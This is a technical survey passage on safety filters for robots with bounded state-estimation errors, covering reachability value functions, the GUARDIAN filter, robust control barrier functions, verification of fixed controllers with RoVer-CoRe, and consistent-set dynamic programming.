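In the braking example, let the errors be at most 0.2 m in distance and 0.1 m/s in speed. At an estimated 2 m/s, the worst case is a vehicle that is 0.2 m closer and 0.1 m/s faster, which lowers $V$ by

$$0.2 + \frac{2.1^2 - 2^2}{4} \approx 0.30 \text{ m}.$$

At 4 m/s the same errors require a margin of 0.40 m. A single Lipschitz constant that covers all speeds up to 10 m/s would require 1.14 m even at 2 m/s, so computing the worst case at the current estimate allows a smaller margin. The filter must also add a margin for the time between two checks.

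For this vehicle, a margin is enough. Full braking is the best command in every state, so an error in the state estimate affects only when the filter has to intervene.

### Two safe states without a common safe command

A margin isn't enough for robots that have to choose between commands. Suppose a robot moving forward at a steady speed will reach a pillar in 0.6 seconds. It can also move sideways at up to 1 m/s. To pass the pillar, it must be more than 0.5 m to one side of the pillar's centre line when it gets there. Its measurements show it is now 0.2 m from the centre line, but not on which side.

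If the robot is on the right and moves right at full speed, it ends up 0.8 m from the centre line, with 0.3 m to spare. If it is on the left and moves left, the result is the same. So $V = 0.3$ in both states, and the true state is certainly safe.

But the robot has to choose one command. If it moves right and is really on the left, it goes from −0.2 m to +0.4 m and hits the pillar, 0.1 m short of safety. Moving left fails in the same way on the other side, and moving more slowly is worse. In symbols, let $m(x,u)$ be the clearance that command $u$ achieves from state $x$. Then

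$$\min_x \max_u m(x,u) = 0.3, \qquad \max_u \min_x m(x,u) = -0.1.$$

$V$ corresponds to the value on the left, but a robot that can't tell the states apart gets only the value on the right.

The consistent set contains all states compatible with the measurements, the controls applied and the assumed error bounds. Here it has two members. A common safe control is one control input that keeps every state in the consistent set safe, and in this example there is none. (A new measurement might reveal the side in time. A later section covers filters that plan for such measurements.)

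Acting earlier helps if the fallback keeps to one side of the pillar. At 0.8 seconds before the pillar, moving right at full speed clears it from either state, with at least 0.1 m to spare. Suppose the robot is on the centre line and its estimate is off by up to 0.2 m in either direction. When the estimate is close to the centre line, the margin rule hands over to the fallback about 0.7 seconds before the pillar. That is early enough if the robot then keeps to one side, but a certainty-equivalent fallback chooses the side again with every new estimate. If the estimates alternate between left and right, the robot weaves around the centre line until half a second remains, when it can no longer clear the pillar on either side.

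### GUARDIAN

In February 2026, Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, presented a reachability filter that searches for a common safe control. They designed it for robots that use a neural network to estimate the state from camera images or other sensor data. Such networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to the input that cause large errors in the output. At each time step, the filter works as follows:

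1. It assumes that an attacker has changed each value in the observation by at most a known amount. The unaltered observation then lies in a small box around the received one.
2. A verification tool computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's output for every observation in that box.
3. The filter widens these limits by the largest error that the network makes without an attack. The result is a box of states, $\mathcal{X}_t$, which contains the true state.
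4. For a command $u$, the filter computes the worst value that any state in the box could have at the next step,

$$\Phi(\mathcal{X}_t,u) = \min_{x \in \mathcal{X}_t} \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V(f(x,u,d)),$$

where $f$ now gives the next state instead of a rate of change.

5. It then applies

$$u_t = \begin{cases} u_{\text{nom}} & \text{if } \Phi(\mathcal{X}_t,u_{\text{nom}}) > 0, \\ \arg\max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \Phi(\mathcal{X}_t,u) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

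Rober and colleagues count $V = 0$ as safe, so their condition is $\Phi \ge 0$. Any command with $\Phi > 0$ is a common safe control for the whole box.

The filter builds the box from recent observations alone. It doesn't use earlier boxes to rule out states the robot could not have reached by now, so $\mathcal{X}_t$ may be larger than necessary. A larger box can make the filter more cautious but doesn't affect the guarantee.

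### The two assumptions behind the theorem

Rober and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in the safe set stays there at every time step if the error bounds are correct and two other assumptions hold.

The first condition is that $V$ must be smooth in the region around the boundary of the safe set, and for any convex set of states in that region, there must be one direction in which changing the command never lowers $V$ in any of the states. For a robot with a single input, this means that either a higher input is at least as good in all these states, or a lower one is. A designer can check this condition before the robot moves.

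The second assumption limits the size of the errors. Whenever the filter intervenes, the whole box and every state the robot could reach in the next step must lie in this region. The filter can check this only while the robot is running. Rober and colleagues add that the assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. For example, the box may extend beyond the region as long as its states outside the region are safe.

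The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the true state is safe now. If the filter applies a command with $\Phi > 0$, every state in the box, including the true one, leads to a safe state. If no such command exists, the filter applies the most extreme input in the preferred direction. Because the true state is safe, some command would keep it safe, and the extreme input is at least as good as that command in every state in the box. The true state therefore stays safe, even if no command could keep some of the other states in the box safe.

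One step of the proof compares two commands by their effect on $V$ at the next state, but the first assumption evaluates the slope of $V$ and the effect of the control at the same state. The two match if the control always changes the state in the same way, as it does in all three test systems.

The braking vehicle satisfies the first assumption, since braking harder never lowers $V$. A vehicle between two walls satisfies it too. It should steer away from the nearer wall, and that direction is clear unless the estimate is so imprecise that the vehicle could be near either one.

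The pillar example violates the assumption. Moving right raises $V$ if the robot is on the right and lowers it if the robot is on the left. $V$ also has a kink on the centre line, so it isn't smooth there. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an obstacle that the robot could pass on either side, if it is still uncertain which side the robot is on when the filter has to act.

The argument also covers only robots with a single input. Rober and colleagues expect the filter to work in practice with more inputs but leave that case to future work.

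### Tests on a runway and among landmarks

In the first simulation, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from 8-by-16-pixel images rendered by a flight simulator. Without a filter, an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.021 steered the aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting state. Each step took about 0.032 seconds to compute, less than the 0.1 seconds between steps.

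To check the theorem, Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 sample trajectories of states that matched the observations. All of them stayed on the runway, even though the box extended beyond the safe set for about 3 m of the run. There, the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, which moved every sample in a safe direction. The simulation put any sample that left the box back into it, so not every sample followed an exact trajectory of the aircraft.

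The second simulation shows why a fixed margin can be wasteful. A vehicle follows a circle inside a 10 by 10 m area and estimates its state from its measured distances to four landmarks. An attacker changes each measurement by up to 0.05 m so that the estimate shifts towards the centre and the vehicle drifts outwards. The attack caused larger errors when most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal than when they formed a square, because landmarks in a line give little information about position perpendicular to that line. The verified boxes were larger where the geometry was poor, and the filter kept the vehicle further from the edge there. All 20 sample trajectories in each arrangement stayed inside the area. A standard reachability filter that treated the estimate as exact did not keep the vehicle inside. The vehicle has two inputs, but its motion splits into two independent parts with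 one input each.

GUARDIAN computes $V$ on a grid, so it is limited to a few state variables like the grid methods in the first section.

### The same problem for barrier functions

Most earlier work on bounded estimation errors uses control barrier functions. Instead of solving for $V$, the designer writes down a function $h$ that is positive in the allowed region and zero on its edge. The filter then requires that

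$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The robot may approach the edge, but more and more slowly. For a model $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$ with a single input, the requirement takes the form

$$a(x) + b(x)\,u \ge 0, \qquad a = \nabla h \cdot f + \alpha(h), \quad b = \nabla h \cdot g.$$

A state with $b > 0$ sets a lower limit on $u$, and a state with $b < 0$ sets an upper limit. If the consistent set contains states of both kinds, the lower limit may exceed the upper one, and then no input satisfies the requirement in every state.

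*A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives a small example. The system $\dot{x} = x + u$ must stay between −1 and 1, with $h = 1 - x^2$ and $\alpha(h) = h$, so that $a = 1 - 3x^2$ and $b = -2x$. Suppose the estimate is 0 and the error can be up to 0.7. The input must be at most −0.34 if the true state is 0.7 and at least +0.34 if it is −0.7, so no single input works for both. Every estimate has an input that works for all possible true states only if the error is at most $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

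They also prove that if $b$ never changes sign in the allowed region and the input has no limits, a common input exists however large the error. This corresponds to GUARDIAN's condition that one direction is safe in every state.

### Measurement-robust and robust barriers

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from the requirement that one input satisfy the barrier condition in every possible state. Since this is hard to check in general, they replace it with a stricter condition at the estimate alone. For a single input, it reads

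$$a(\hat{x}) + b(\hat{x})\,u - e\,\big(k_a + k_b |u|\big) \ge 0,$$

where $k_a$ and $k_b$ bound how fast $a$ and $b$ can change with the state. The subtracted term covers the largest possible difference between the estimate and the true state. If a controller satisfies this condition at every estimate and depends smoothly enough on the measurements, the robot stays in the allowed region.

A larger input also increases the subtracted term. If $e k_b \ge |b(\hat{x})|$, pushing harder adds at least as much uncertainty as safety, and the robot is safe only if its natural motion is safe enough, meaning $a(\hat{x}) > e k_a$. A measurement-robust barrier therefore exists only if, at every estimate,

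$$e < \max\left\{ \frac{|b(\hat{x})|}{k_b},\; \frac{a(\hat{x})}{k_a} \right\}.$$

For the system $\dot{x} = x + u$, the constants are $k_a = 6$ and $k_b = 2$, and the condition holds everywhere only for errors below about 0.15. A common input exists for errors up to 0.58, so the simplification here reduces the tolerable error by almost three quarters.

Dean and colleagues tested the measurement-robust filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. When the measured pitch angle was off by a constant 0.2, the Segway left the allowed region with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the measurement-robust one.

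Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, take another route. When a controller uses $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$, it issues a somewhat different command, so they treat an error in the state as an error in the command. The robust barrier condition, in one of its simplest forms, is

$$a(x) + b(x)\,u \ge \gamma_1 |b(x)| + \gamma_2\, b(x)^2,$$

with two positive constants that the designer chooses. If the command is off by at most $w$, the left side can lose up to $w|b|$. When $w \le \gamma_1$, the first term on the right covers the loss and the original region stays safe. When $w$ is larger, the uncovered part is at most $(w - \gamma_1)^2/(4\gamma_2)$. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the guarantee then weakens to

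$$h(x) \ge -\frac{(w-\gamma_1)^2}{4\gamma_2}.$$

With $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 1$ and a command error of 1.5, $h$ can fall to −0.06. In the example with $h = 1 - x^2$, the state could then reach 1.03 instead of 1. The filter now keeps the state in a slightly larger region, and the added part belongs to the failure set. This is acceptable if the designer left enough room for it around the real obstacle.

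If the input has no limits, a robust barrier exists whenever an ordinary one does, because the extra terms vanish where $b = 0$. The designer needs the error bound to work out what the filter guarantees, but not to build it. However, the command error depends on the controller as well as on the state error. If a controller switches the side on which it passes a pillar at the pillar's centre line, a tiny position error there can reverse the command.

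*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Das, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) makes the robust barrier less cautious by adapting it while the robot is running. When the errors are large, this version also guarantees only an enlarged region.

Rober and colleagues compared all three barrier filters with GUARDIAN on a system with one state variable, which had to stay between −1 and 1. The system's sensor is far less precise at the lower limit. By their measurement formula, a sensor error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4 near −1 but only about 0.02 near 0.95.

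| Filter | Sensor error 0.1 | Sensor error 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | Safe | Safe, more cautious |
| Measurement-robust barrier | Safe, more cautious than GUARDIAN | No valid barrier, the optimisation fails |
| Robust barrier | Safe, needlessly cautious at the upper limit | Leaves the safe set |
| Adaptive robust barrier | Leaves the safe set at the lower limit | Leaves the safe set |

The failures match the theory, because an error of 0.2 is too large for a measurement-robust barrier to exist and the robust barriers protect only an enlarged set. Still, this is one simple system, which GUARDIAN chose and which satisfies its assumption of a single safe direction near each limit. On the pillar example, GUARDIAN would have no guarantee either.

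### Running out of safe commands later

Even if a common safe input exists now, one may not exist later. Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) show this with a system that must stay outside an ellipse around the origin but drifts towards the origin without control. The estimate can be off by 0.5 in each of the two state variables. In simulation, their controller used a common safe input whenever one existed, but trajectories from several starting points still reached a region where none existed.

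A second barrier fixes this by keeping $b(x)$ above a small positive constant. This confines the system to a part of the allowed region where the control always acts on $h$ in the same direction, so a common input always exists. In the pillar example, the robot commits to one side early. The second barrier needs a common input of its own, which may require a third barrier, and so on. The construction works if the chain reaches a stage where the control's effect never changes sign. For the ellipse, two barriers are enough.

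The robot then can't pass on the other side of the obstacle, even when that way is shorter. The results also assume a single input without limits, but the pillar is a problem because the robot can't move sideways faster than 1 m/s.

GUARDIAN respects input limits but has no such remedy. Its second assumption must hold whenever the filter intervenes, but the filter does not steer the robot away from places where the assumption would fail.

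### Simulating the backup manoeuvre from the estimate

van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, deal with input limits and future commands together. An earlier paper, *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, had already combined backup sets with measurement-robust barriers.

The designer first finds a small region, the backup set, and a backup controller that can hold the robot there within its input limits. For a drone, the backup controller could make it hover near a fixed point. While the robot is running, the filter simulates the backup controller from the state estimate over a horizon $T$. It draws a tube around the simulated path, wide enough to contain the path of the true state under the same commands. The estimate passes the test if the whole tube avoids the failure set and ends inside the backup set.

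If an estimate passes, the same sequence of commands brings every state within the error bound safely to the backup set, so these states have a common safe control for the whole horizon. The simulation uses no future measurements, but a second version of the method makes the tube wide enough to cover corrections from them. In the pillar example, if the estimate is on the centre line and the error is at most 0.2 m, a backup controller that always moves right would pass until 0.7 seconds before the pillar.

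Like other barrier filters, this one changes the proposed command as little as possible. If it finds no permitted command, the robot switches to the backup controller, which the theorem guarantees is safe.

How useful this is depends on how fast the tube widens. For a general model, its radius after $\tau$ seconds is

$$e \cdot \exp\big((L_f + L_g \bar{u})\,\tau\big),$$

where $L_f$ and $L_g$ are the Lipschitz constants of $f$ and $g$, and $\bar{u}$ is the largest backup command. In the first simulation of van Wijk and colleagues, a point mass has to stay within 2 units of the origin, with an initial error of up to 0.2 and a horizon of two seconds. The general formula would widen the tube to a radius of about 1.5, which leaves little room. For linear models they derive a tighter formula, which gives about 0.48. If the tube becomes too wide to fit into the backup set, no estimate passes and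 the method certifies nothing.

The backup controller must also hold the robot in the backup set while working from estimates. A controller that reacts more strongly to the state also reacts more strongly to errors in the estimate, so the designer can't simply make it more aggressive. The model has to be exact too, because van Wijk and colleagues leave out disturbances such as wind to focus on the estimation error.

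In the second simulation, a spacecraft must not rotate faster than 0.1 rad/s, and its estimated rotation rate is initially off by up to 0.02 rad/s. The spacecraft exceeded the limit with an ordinary backup filter that treated the estimate as exact, but not with the new filter.

### Where the error bound comes from

Every guarantee in this section depends on a number that someone has to supply. In GUARDIAN, the box combines a proven bound on how far an attack of a given size can move the network's output with an assumed bound on the network's error without an attack. The verification tool provides the first bound, but the designer has to choose the attack size. Rober and colleagues take the second bound as given. For a camera on a runway, that bound would have to hold in every kind of light and weather in which the aircraft taxis, and the verification tool cannot establish that it does.

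Dean and colleagues derive a bound from the training data. They model the error at a state $x$ as

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le c_1 r + \frac{c_2}{\sqrt{N_r(x)}},$$

where $N_r(x)$ is the number of training examples within distance $r$ of $x$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Four times as many examples halve the second term. The first term falls only with a smaller radius, which leaves fewer examples to count. The formula shows a designer where to collect more data, namely at states where the barrier tolerates little error. But Dean and colleagues call it a simplified model, and they link it to a bound that holds only with high probability, for one class of regression methods. They also assume that each measurement determines the state uniquely, which rules out a sensor that can't distinguish left from right.

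The bound can be slightly wrong even in a simulation. The Segway estimated its position and pitch from camera images after training on 800 images. The filter assumed an error of at most 0.2, but the largest error during the run was 0.201. The Segway still stayed in the allowed region.

A state estimator with a known structure can provide an error bound without training data. Many estimators predict the next state from the model, then correct the prediction in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted measurements (the innovation). For linear models, van Wijk and colleagues compute how the initial error decays and how much error the measurement noise can keep adding. In the point-mass simulation, the noise was at most 0.02, and by their formula the bound falls to about 0.04. For the spacecraft, which uses a nonlinear estimator, they assume a bound that shrinks over time.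 In *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, Agrawal and Panagou (2022) design the estimator and the safe controller together for bounded disturbances and measurement errors.

As with the certified map, the guarantee needs a hard limit on the errors. Normally distributed noise has no such limit, so the covariance from a Kalman filter doesn't provide one. A later section treats Kalman filter estimates as probability distributions.

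## Verifying a fixed controller that acts on estimates

The filters in the last section must choose a command when the exact state is unknown. The problem is easier if the designer has already fixed the controller and only wants to find the states from which it avoids failure.

Let $\pi$ be a controller that turns a state estimate into a command, and let the estimate be $\hat{x} = x + e$, where the error $e$ lies in a bounded set $\mathcal{E}$. Substituting $u = \pi(x+e)$ into the model gives

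$$\dot{x} = f(x,\pi(x+e),d).$$

The control is no longer a free input. The two inputs that remain, $d$ and $e$, are both bounded and may both take their worst values, so the error is now an ordinary disturbance. Standard reachability then applies, with the value function

$$V_\pi(x,t) = \inf_{d(\cdot),\,e(\cdot)} \; \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l(\xi(\tau)).$$

Wherever $V_\pi > 0$, this controller avoids failure for all errors and disturbances within their bounds. In this section, the backward reachable tube is the set where $V_\pi \le 0$. Another controller might still be safe in that set.

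Adding the estimation error $e$ as a disturbance doesn't help when the control still has to be chosen, because the standard game lets the control depend on the true state. The best strategy would then ignore the estimate, and the computed safe set would be too large. A fixed controller avoids this problem because it acts only on the estimate.

For example, suppose the robot from the last section is on the pillar's centre line, two seconds before reaching it, and its estimate can be off by 0.2 m. With exact knowledge, it could clear the pillar by 1.5 m. As the last section explained, the robot can hit the pillar if its controller chooses a side again with every new estimate. A controller that always moves right ignores the estimate, so it clears the pillar by 1.5 m.

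### The closed-loop Hamiltonian

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, built a framework called RoVer-CoRe on this substitution. At every grid point, the solver needs the closed-loop Hamiltonian

$$H(x,\nabla V_\pi) = \min_{d \in \mathcal{D},\, e \in \mathcal{E}} \nabla V_\pi \cdot f(x,\pi(x+e),d).$$

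The minimum over $e$ is the difficult part, because the error passes through the controller, which may be a neural network.

For some controllers the solver can find this minimum exactly. If the controller is a simple feedback formula, the worst error may be clear from the formula, and if it is a table of commands, the solver can check every entry within the error bounds. The computation then also yields the worst-case errors, which give a failing trajectory from each unsafe state.

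For other controllers, RoVer-CoRe computes a lower and an upper limit for each component of the command, over all permitted errors. These limits define a box $\mathcal{U}_\pi(x)$ that contains every command the controller could issue at $x$, and

$$H(x,\nabla V_\pi) \ge \min_{d \in \mathcal{D},\, u \in \mathcal{U}_\pi(x)} \nabla V_\pi \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

Solving with the right-hand side means allowing any command in the box and taking the worst case. This covers every trajectory of the real system and some that it cannot produce, so the computed value may be too low but never too high. Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025) prove a corresponding result for a Hamiltonian estimated from recorded trajectories in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*. Their lower bound on $H$ gives a lower bound on $V$, and the resulting safe set lies inside the true one.

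The box can make the result conservative in two ways. Its limits may be wider than the controller's true range, and it may contain combinations of inputs that the controller never uses. Suppose a car avoids an obstacle either by braking hard and going straight or by keeping its speed and steering sharply, depending on the estimate. The box also contains keeping its speed and going straight, which causes a crash. With a single input that enters the model linearly, the second problem disappears, because the worst command is always at one end of the interval. Both case studies by Lin and colleagues have a single input.

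### An aircraft on a runway

The first case study is a taxiing task like the one used to test GUARDIAN, with the same speed and runway limits. From the camera images, a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset $p$ and heading error $\theta$, and the controller turns the aircraft at the rate

$$u = \tan(a\hat{p} + b\hat{\theta}), \qquad a = -0.013, \quad b = -0.44.$$

Since the tangent increases with its argument here, the worst error in each estimate is always at one end of its range. If $\bar{e}_p$ and $\bar{e}_\theta$ are the error bounds and $\beta$ is the derivative of $V_\pi$ with respect to heading, the worst errors are

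$$e_p = -\text{sign}(\beta a)\,\bar{e}_p, \qquad e_\theta = -\text{sign}(\beta b)\,\bar{e}_\theta,$$

so the Hamiltonian is exact. Each value function covers 20 seconds on a grid with 101 points per dimension, and took at most two seconds to compute on a graphics processor.

Lin and colleagues set the error bounds to cover a given share of the errors observed on test images made with a flight simulator. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points along it, they verified that the controller was safe with bounds covering up to 99.68% of those errors, but it was unsafe at 99.7%.

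Errors in heading matter so much because of the controller's gains. If the heading estimate is off by a constant 0.1 rad (about 6 degrees), the aircraft settles where the controller's two terms cancel, which is $0.44 \cdot 0.1/0.013 \approx 3.4$ m from the centreline. A constant error of 1 m in the sideways offset shifts it by only 1 m.

To tune the controller, Lin and colleagues computed the value at the starting state for many pairs of gains and found some that were safe at 99.7% coverage. They also examined two pairs that were not. In one, a large gain on the offset made the aircraft overcorrect and leave the runway. In the other, a large gain on the heading made it drift off the runway while its estimates showed it aligned with the centreline.

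The 99.68% coverage is measured per image, and each run contains many images, so it does not mean that 99.68% of runs are safe. However, a brief error outside the covered range does not necessarily cause a failure, because the proof allows for errors that stay at the worst values in that range for the whole run.

### A rover in the dark

The second case study is a rover that drives at 1 m/s around obstacles during the lunar night. It estimates its motion from camera images. While its headlights are off, the error bounds grow by 0.1 m per second in each position coordinate and 0.02 rad per second in heading. Switching the lights on resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

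Lin and colleagues verified two controllers over five seconds of darkness. One was a model predictive controller, which plans ahead with a motion model and had its commands stored on a grid. The other was a neural network trained to imitate it. They found the first controller's command limits by checking the stored entries, and the network's by using the verification tool α,β-CROWN. Computing the limits took about 30 minutes on a grid of 100 million states and times, and solving for the value function took another 20 seconds.

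The network's backward reachable tube was consistently larger. Lin and colleagues attribute this to imperfect imitation and to loose bounds from the verification tool, so some states inside the tube may be safe.

Simulating the predictive controller with random errors, using 10,000 trajectories from every grid state, missed many unsafe states that the reachability computation found. The simulation estimates had settled after a tenth of the samples, so more sampling would probably not have helped. Random errors tend to cancel out along a trajectory, so they seldom produce the worst case, in which errors keep pushing the rover towards an obstacle.

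The same computation can determine when the rover should switch on its lights. With the lights always on, the rover is safe outside the tube computed for zero error. Lin and colleagues treat that tube as the failure set and compute, for each state, how soon the growing errors could drive the rover into it. The rover can stay dark for that long and be safe once the lights come on. In simulation, this policy kept the rover safe from starting states that had previously led to collisions, and it switched the lights on slightly earlier for the neural network.

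### Comparison with NNV 2.0

NNV 2.0 is a widely used tool for verifying systems with neural-network controllers. It propagates whole sets of states through the network and the motion model, and encloses the result in a simple shape at each step. Lin and colleagues compared it with RoVer-CoRe on the same network, using a rover problem with one circular obstacle of 1 m radius and fixed error bounds of 0.5 m in each position coordinate and 0.1 rad in heading. The table gives the volume of the backward reachable tube in position and heading.

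| Horizon | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 m²·rad | 50.9 m²·rad | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 m²·rad | 94.9 m²·rad | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 m²·rad | 162.2 m²·rad | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 m²·rad | 260.9 m²·rad | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 m²·rad | 365.3 m²·rad | 3.17 |

The state space has a volume of about 1,257 m²·rad, so at 2.5 seconds RoVer-CoRe excludes 9% of it and NNV excludes 29%. The gap grows because each enclosing shape includes some states the system cannot reach, and the next step starts from the whole shape. A tighter NNV setting reduced the ratio at one second to 2.04 but became impractical for longer horizons. RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.

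NNV's reachable sets are larger partly because NNV is designed to enclose every reachable state. RoVer-CoRe computes its solution on a grid, so the solution is approximate and the method can handle only a few state variables.

### Simulated images instead of an error bound

The aircraft study uses the same error bounds everywhere on the runway, so it cannot show where the network's estimates are wrong. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, had studied the same controller without an error bound. Because a grid solver needs only the controller's command at each grid point, they placed the aircraft at about a million grid states in the flight simulator, rendered the camera image at each one, ran the network on it and stored the command. They then solved for the backward reachable tube and examined the images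 along trajectories that failed.

At one place, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images, the aircraft stayed on the runway. At night the marking was too dark to cause this error, but in other places the network could no longer detect the centreline properly. The tube was also larger to the right of the centreline, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway from that side.

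The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimated that simulating a trajectory from every grid state would take 67.5 days. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find the marking failure once.

They also analysed an indoor robot with five state variables. It clipped table corners, tried to drive through gaps narrower than itself and ran into a glass door. It also drove into a wall that the network seemed to treat as open floor, but avoided it after they changed the wall's colour in the images.

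This computation is a good way to find failures, but it cannot rule them out, so the results do not certify the controller for real images. The simulator provides one image per state, while a real camera may capture rain, dirt or shadows missing from that image. The difference between morning and night shows how much the conditions can matter. The computation also does not check images between grid points, which are 1.5 m apart along the runway.

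Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal's follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), used DeepReach to cover three times of day and two cloud conditions. They labelled images by whether the aircraft would later leave the runway, because some large estimation errors were harmless while some small ones led to failure. The aircraft slows whenever a detector trained on these labels flags an image, which reduced the unsafe share of the state space from 25.75% to 14.83%. They used conformal prediction to calibrate the detector to catch 99.5% of dangerous images, but it caught only 98–99% at one airport outside the training data, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

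Another approach replaces the camera with a learned image generator that a verification tool can analyse. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did this for the taxiing task. The model in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) generates a single image per state, which simplifies the analysis but leaves out variation in lighting and weather. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, add inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof can cover a stated range of them. For over 80% of the state space in an emergency-braking task with colour images, their procedure determined whether the system was safe. They note that the guarantee applies to the real system only as far as the generator is faithful.

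### Using the result in a safety filter

A filter can use a controller proved safe when acting on estimates as its fallback. Suppose $\pi$ is this controller and $V_\pi$ is its converged value function. The filter passes the nominal command while every state in the consistent set has $V_\pi > \varepsilon$, and otherwise switches to $\pi$. If $\varepsilon$ covers any drop in $V_\pi$ between checks, the true state is still in the verified safe set at the switch, and $\pi$ keeps it there despite the estimation errors.

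This also provides a common safe control. The command $\pi(\hat{x})$ is safe in every state that has $V_\pi > 0$ and could have produced the estimate $\hat{x}$.

The value function has to converge because a finite-horizon guarantee lasts only as long as the horizon, which was 20 seconds for the aircraft and five for the rover. Choi and colleagues describe the alternative of requiring the system to end in a set where it can remain safely. If the fallback is fixed, the fallback itself must be able to keep the robot in that set.

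A designer can also test an existing filter by treating the filter and the main controller together as $\pi$. Raising the error bounds until an important starting state becomes unsafe shows how much error the filter tolerates. If the main controller is a person, the worst case can include every command the filter would pass through for some permitted estimate. The test still needs a model of the whole control loop, which Rober and colleagues consider difficult to obtain for complicated systems.

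Neither use finds the largest set of states from which a robot could stay safe using its measurements. If $V_\pi \le 0$, this controller may fail, but another might not, as the two pillar controllers show. Tuning the gains improves the result only within one family of controllers. A controller that remembers earlier estimates might do better, since real errors often change slowly, but the worst case here allows them to jump. Finding the best of all controllers that use measurements requires solving a game with partial information, which Lin and colleagues leave to future work.

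## Information states and the exact safety problem

Verifying one controller leaves open whether a better one exists. The exact safety problem is to find the largest safety margin that any controller could guarantee with the robot's own sensors. Such a controller may use everything the robot has measured and every command it has issued, but nothing else. In discrete time, with steps numbered by $k$,

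$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k,d_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k,\eta_k), \qquad u_k = \pi_k(y_0,\dots,y_k,\,u_0,\dots,u_{k-1}).$$

The measurement $y_k$ depends on the state and on a measurement error $\eta_k$ from a bounded set $\mathcal{N}$. The strategy $\pi$ must work for all disturbances and measurement errors within their bounds.

The record of measurements and commands grows with every step, so no table could list the right command for every possible record. An information state is a summary of the record that is sufficient for choosing the next command. For worst-case safety, the consistent set is an information state.

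### Updating the consistent set

Let $\mathcal{X}_k$ be the set of states that the robot could be in at step $k$. After it applies a command $u$ and receives the reading $y$, the new set is

$$\mathcal{X}_{u,y} = \big\{\, x' = f(x,u,d) \;:\; x \in \mathcal{X}_k,\; d \in \mathcal{D},\; y = h(x',\eta) \text{ for some } \eta \in \mathcal{N} \,\big\}.$$

For each update, the robot first moves every state in the old set through the dynamics, with every permitted disturbance. It then keeps only the states that could have produced the new reading.

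Suppose the braking vehicle has a known speed of 2 m/s and the wall is between 2.8 and 3.2 m away. After the vehicle coasts for 0.1 seconds, the distance must be between 2.6 and 3.0 m. A range sensor accurate to 0.2 m now reads 2.7 m, which allows 2.5 to 2.9 m. Only distances from 2.6 to 2.9 m fit both, which is a narrower range than the sensor alone gives. If the sensor had read 3.3 m, no distance would have fit both, so the model or one of the error bounds would have to be wrong.

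*On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) describes this recursion for linear systems and credits it to earlier work.

### A value function over sets

Dynamic programming works on consistent sets much as it does on states. Let $J_k(\mathcal{X})$ be the largest margin that a measurement-based strategy can guarantee from step $k$ until the last step $T$, when all the robot knows is that its state lies in $\mathcal{X}$. Then

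$$J_T(\mathcal{X}) = \min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} l(x), \qquad J_k(\mathcal{X}) = \min\Big\{ \min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} l(x),\; \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \min_{y} J_{k+1}(\mathcal{X}_{u,y}) \Big\},$$

where $y$ ranges over all readings that could follow the command. The robot chooses $u$ before it knows the next reading, but it chooses all later commands afterwards. This is how the value function takes future information into account.

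A filter based on $J$ would pass the nominal command if $J_{k+1}(\mathcal{X}_{u,y}) > 0$ for every possible reading, and otherwise apply the maximising command. If $J$ is positive now, some command keeps it positive whatever the next reading is, so the filter always has a safe command before step $T$. It doesn't need GUARDIAN's assumption that one direction is safe in every state.

The value of a set is never higher than the smallest $V$ among its members:

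$$J_k(\mathcal{X}) \le \min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} V_k(x).$$

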